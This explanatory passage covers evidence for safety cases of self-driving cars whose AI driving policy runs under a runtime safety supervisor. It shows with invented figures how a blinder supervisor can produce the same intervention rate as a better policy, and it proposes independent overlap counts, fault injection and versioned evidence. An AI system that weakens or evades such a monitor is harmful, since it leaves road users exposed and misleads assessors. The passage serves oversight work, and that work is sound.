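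A company may present a falling intervention rate as progress. In the invented figures below, given per 10,000 crossings, two software updates each halve that rate. For simplicity, every intervention in this example responds to a real overlap.

| | Before the update | Better policy | Blinder supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Overlaps counted from recordings | 42 | 21 | 42 |
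| Overlaps that the supervisor missed | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Share of overlaps detected | 95% | 95% | 48% |

The intervention rate is the same after the update that improves the policy and the update that only makes the supervisor detect less. The independent count of overlaps distinguishes the two updates, because it falls after the first and stays constant after the second.

It would take too long to tell the supervisors apart by counting crashes. If one in twenty missed overlaps ends in a crash, the supervisor that misses more overlaps leads to an average of 1.1 crashes in 10,000 crossings, with a one-in-three chance of none.

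The independent count relies on the car's recordings, so it also misses anything that none of the car's sensors registered, such as a cyclist. Some of the evidence should therefore come from other sources, such as roadside cameras at a few intersections or extra sensors on a sample of the fleet. Injecting the same set of faults after each update provides a further check that does not depend on what happened in traffic.

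The overlap count can also fall because someone has made the safety-critical area smaller, so analysts should calculate the count with both the old area and the new one.

### Which changes call for new evidence

Each result in a safety case applies to one combination of policy, supervisor, sensors, area and operating conditions. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning the contracts between components and updating them as the model, its training data and its surroundings change. If test reports carry the same version numbers, an assessor can see which reports an update has made obsolete.

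| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Demand rate, coverage, false interventions | Braking tests, delay, proof of the switching logic |
| New city | Detection tests, mix of demands, assumptions about local drivers, braking on local slopes and surfaces | Delay, proof of the switching logic |
| New sensors | Detection tests, injected faults, delay, coverage; the policy's own tests if it uses the same sensors | Braking tests, proof of the switching logic |
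| Changed area | Overlap rate, coverage, false interventions, check against stopping distances | Braking and delay measurements, detection within the range already tested |

A retrained policy requires newly collected demands. Replaying the old demands with an unchanged supervisor will only reproduce the old result, because the supervisor starts from the same states and takes the same actions. The old demands are useful when the supervisor has changed and the policy has not.

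Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes a similar practice. The company applies twelve readiness criteria before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new service areas or introduces new vehicle platforms, and internal committees compare the remaining risk with targets set in advance. These reviews happen at the right times, but Waymo both sets the targets and judges whether it has met them. An outside assessor would want to see separate targets and results for the supervisor.

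Frequent updates make complete reassessment expensive. A Dutch proposal from October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have authorities audit how a company manages its AI development, partly so that they need not approve every model update again. An audit can confirm that a company tests each update, but it cannot replace the test, because retraining can lower a supervisor's coverage even when the policy alone has improved. A workable compromise would let the company release an update without a new approval if it measures coverage on fresh demands and the result is within a limit agreed beforehand. Changes to the area, the braking delay or the rule for handing back control would still need the authority's approval, because they are rarer than policy updates and a company under pressure to reduce needless braking has an incentive to weaken these settings.
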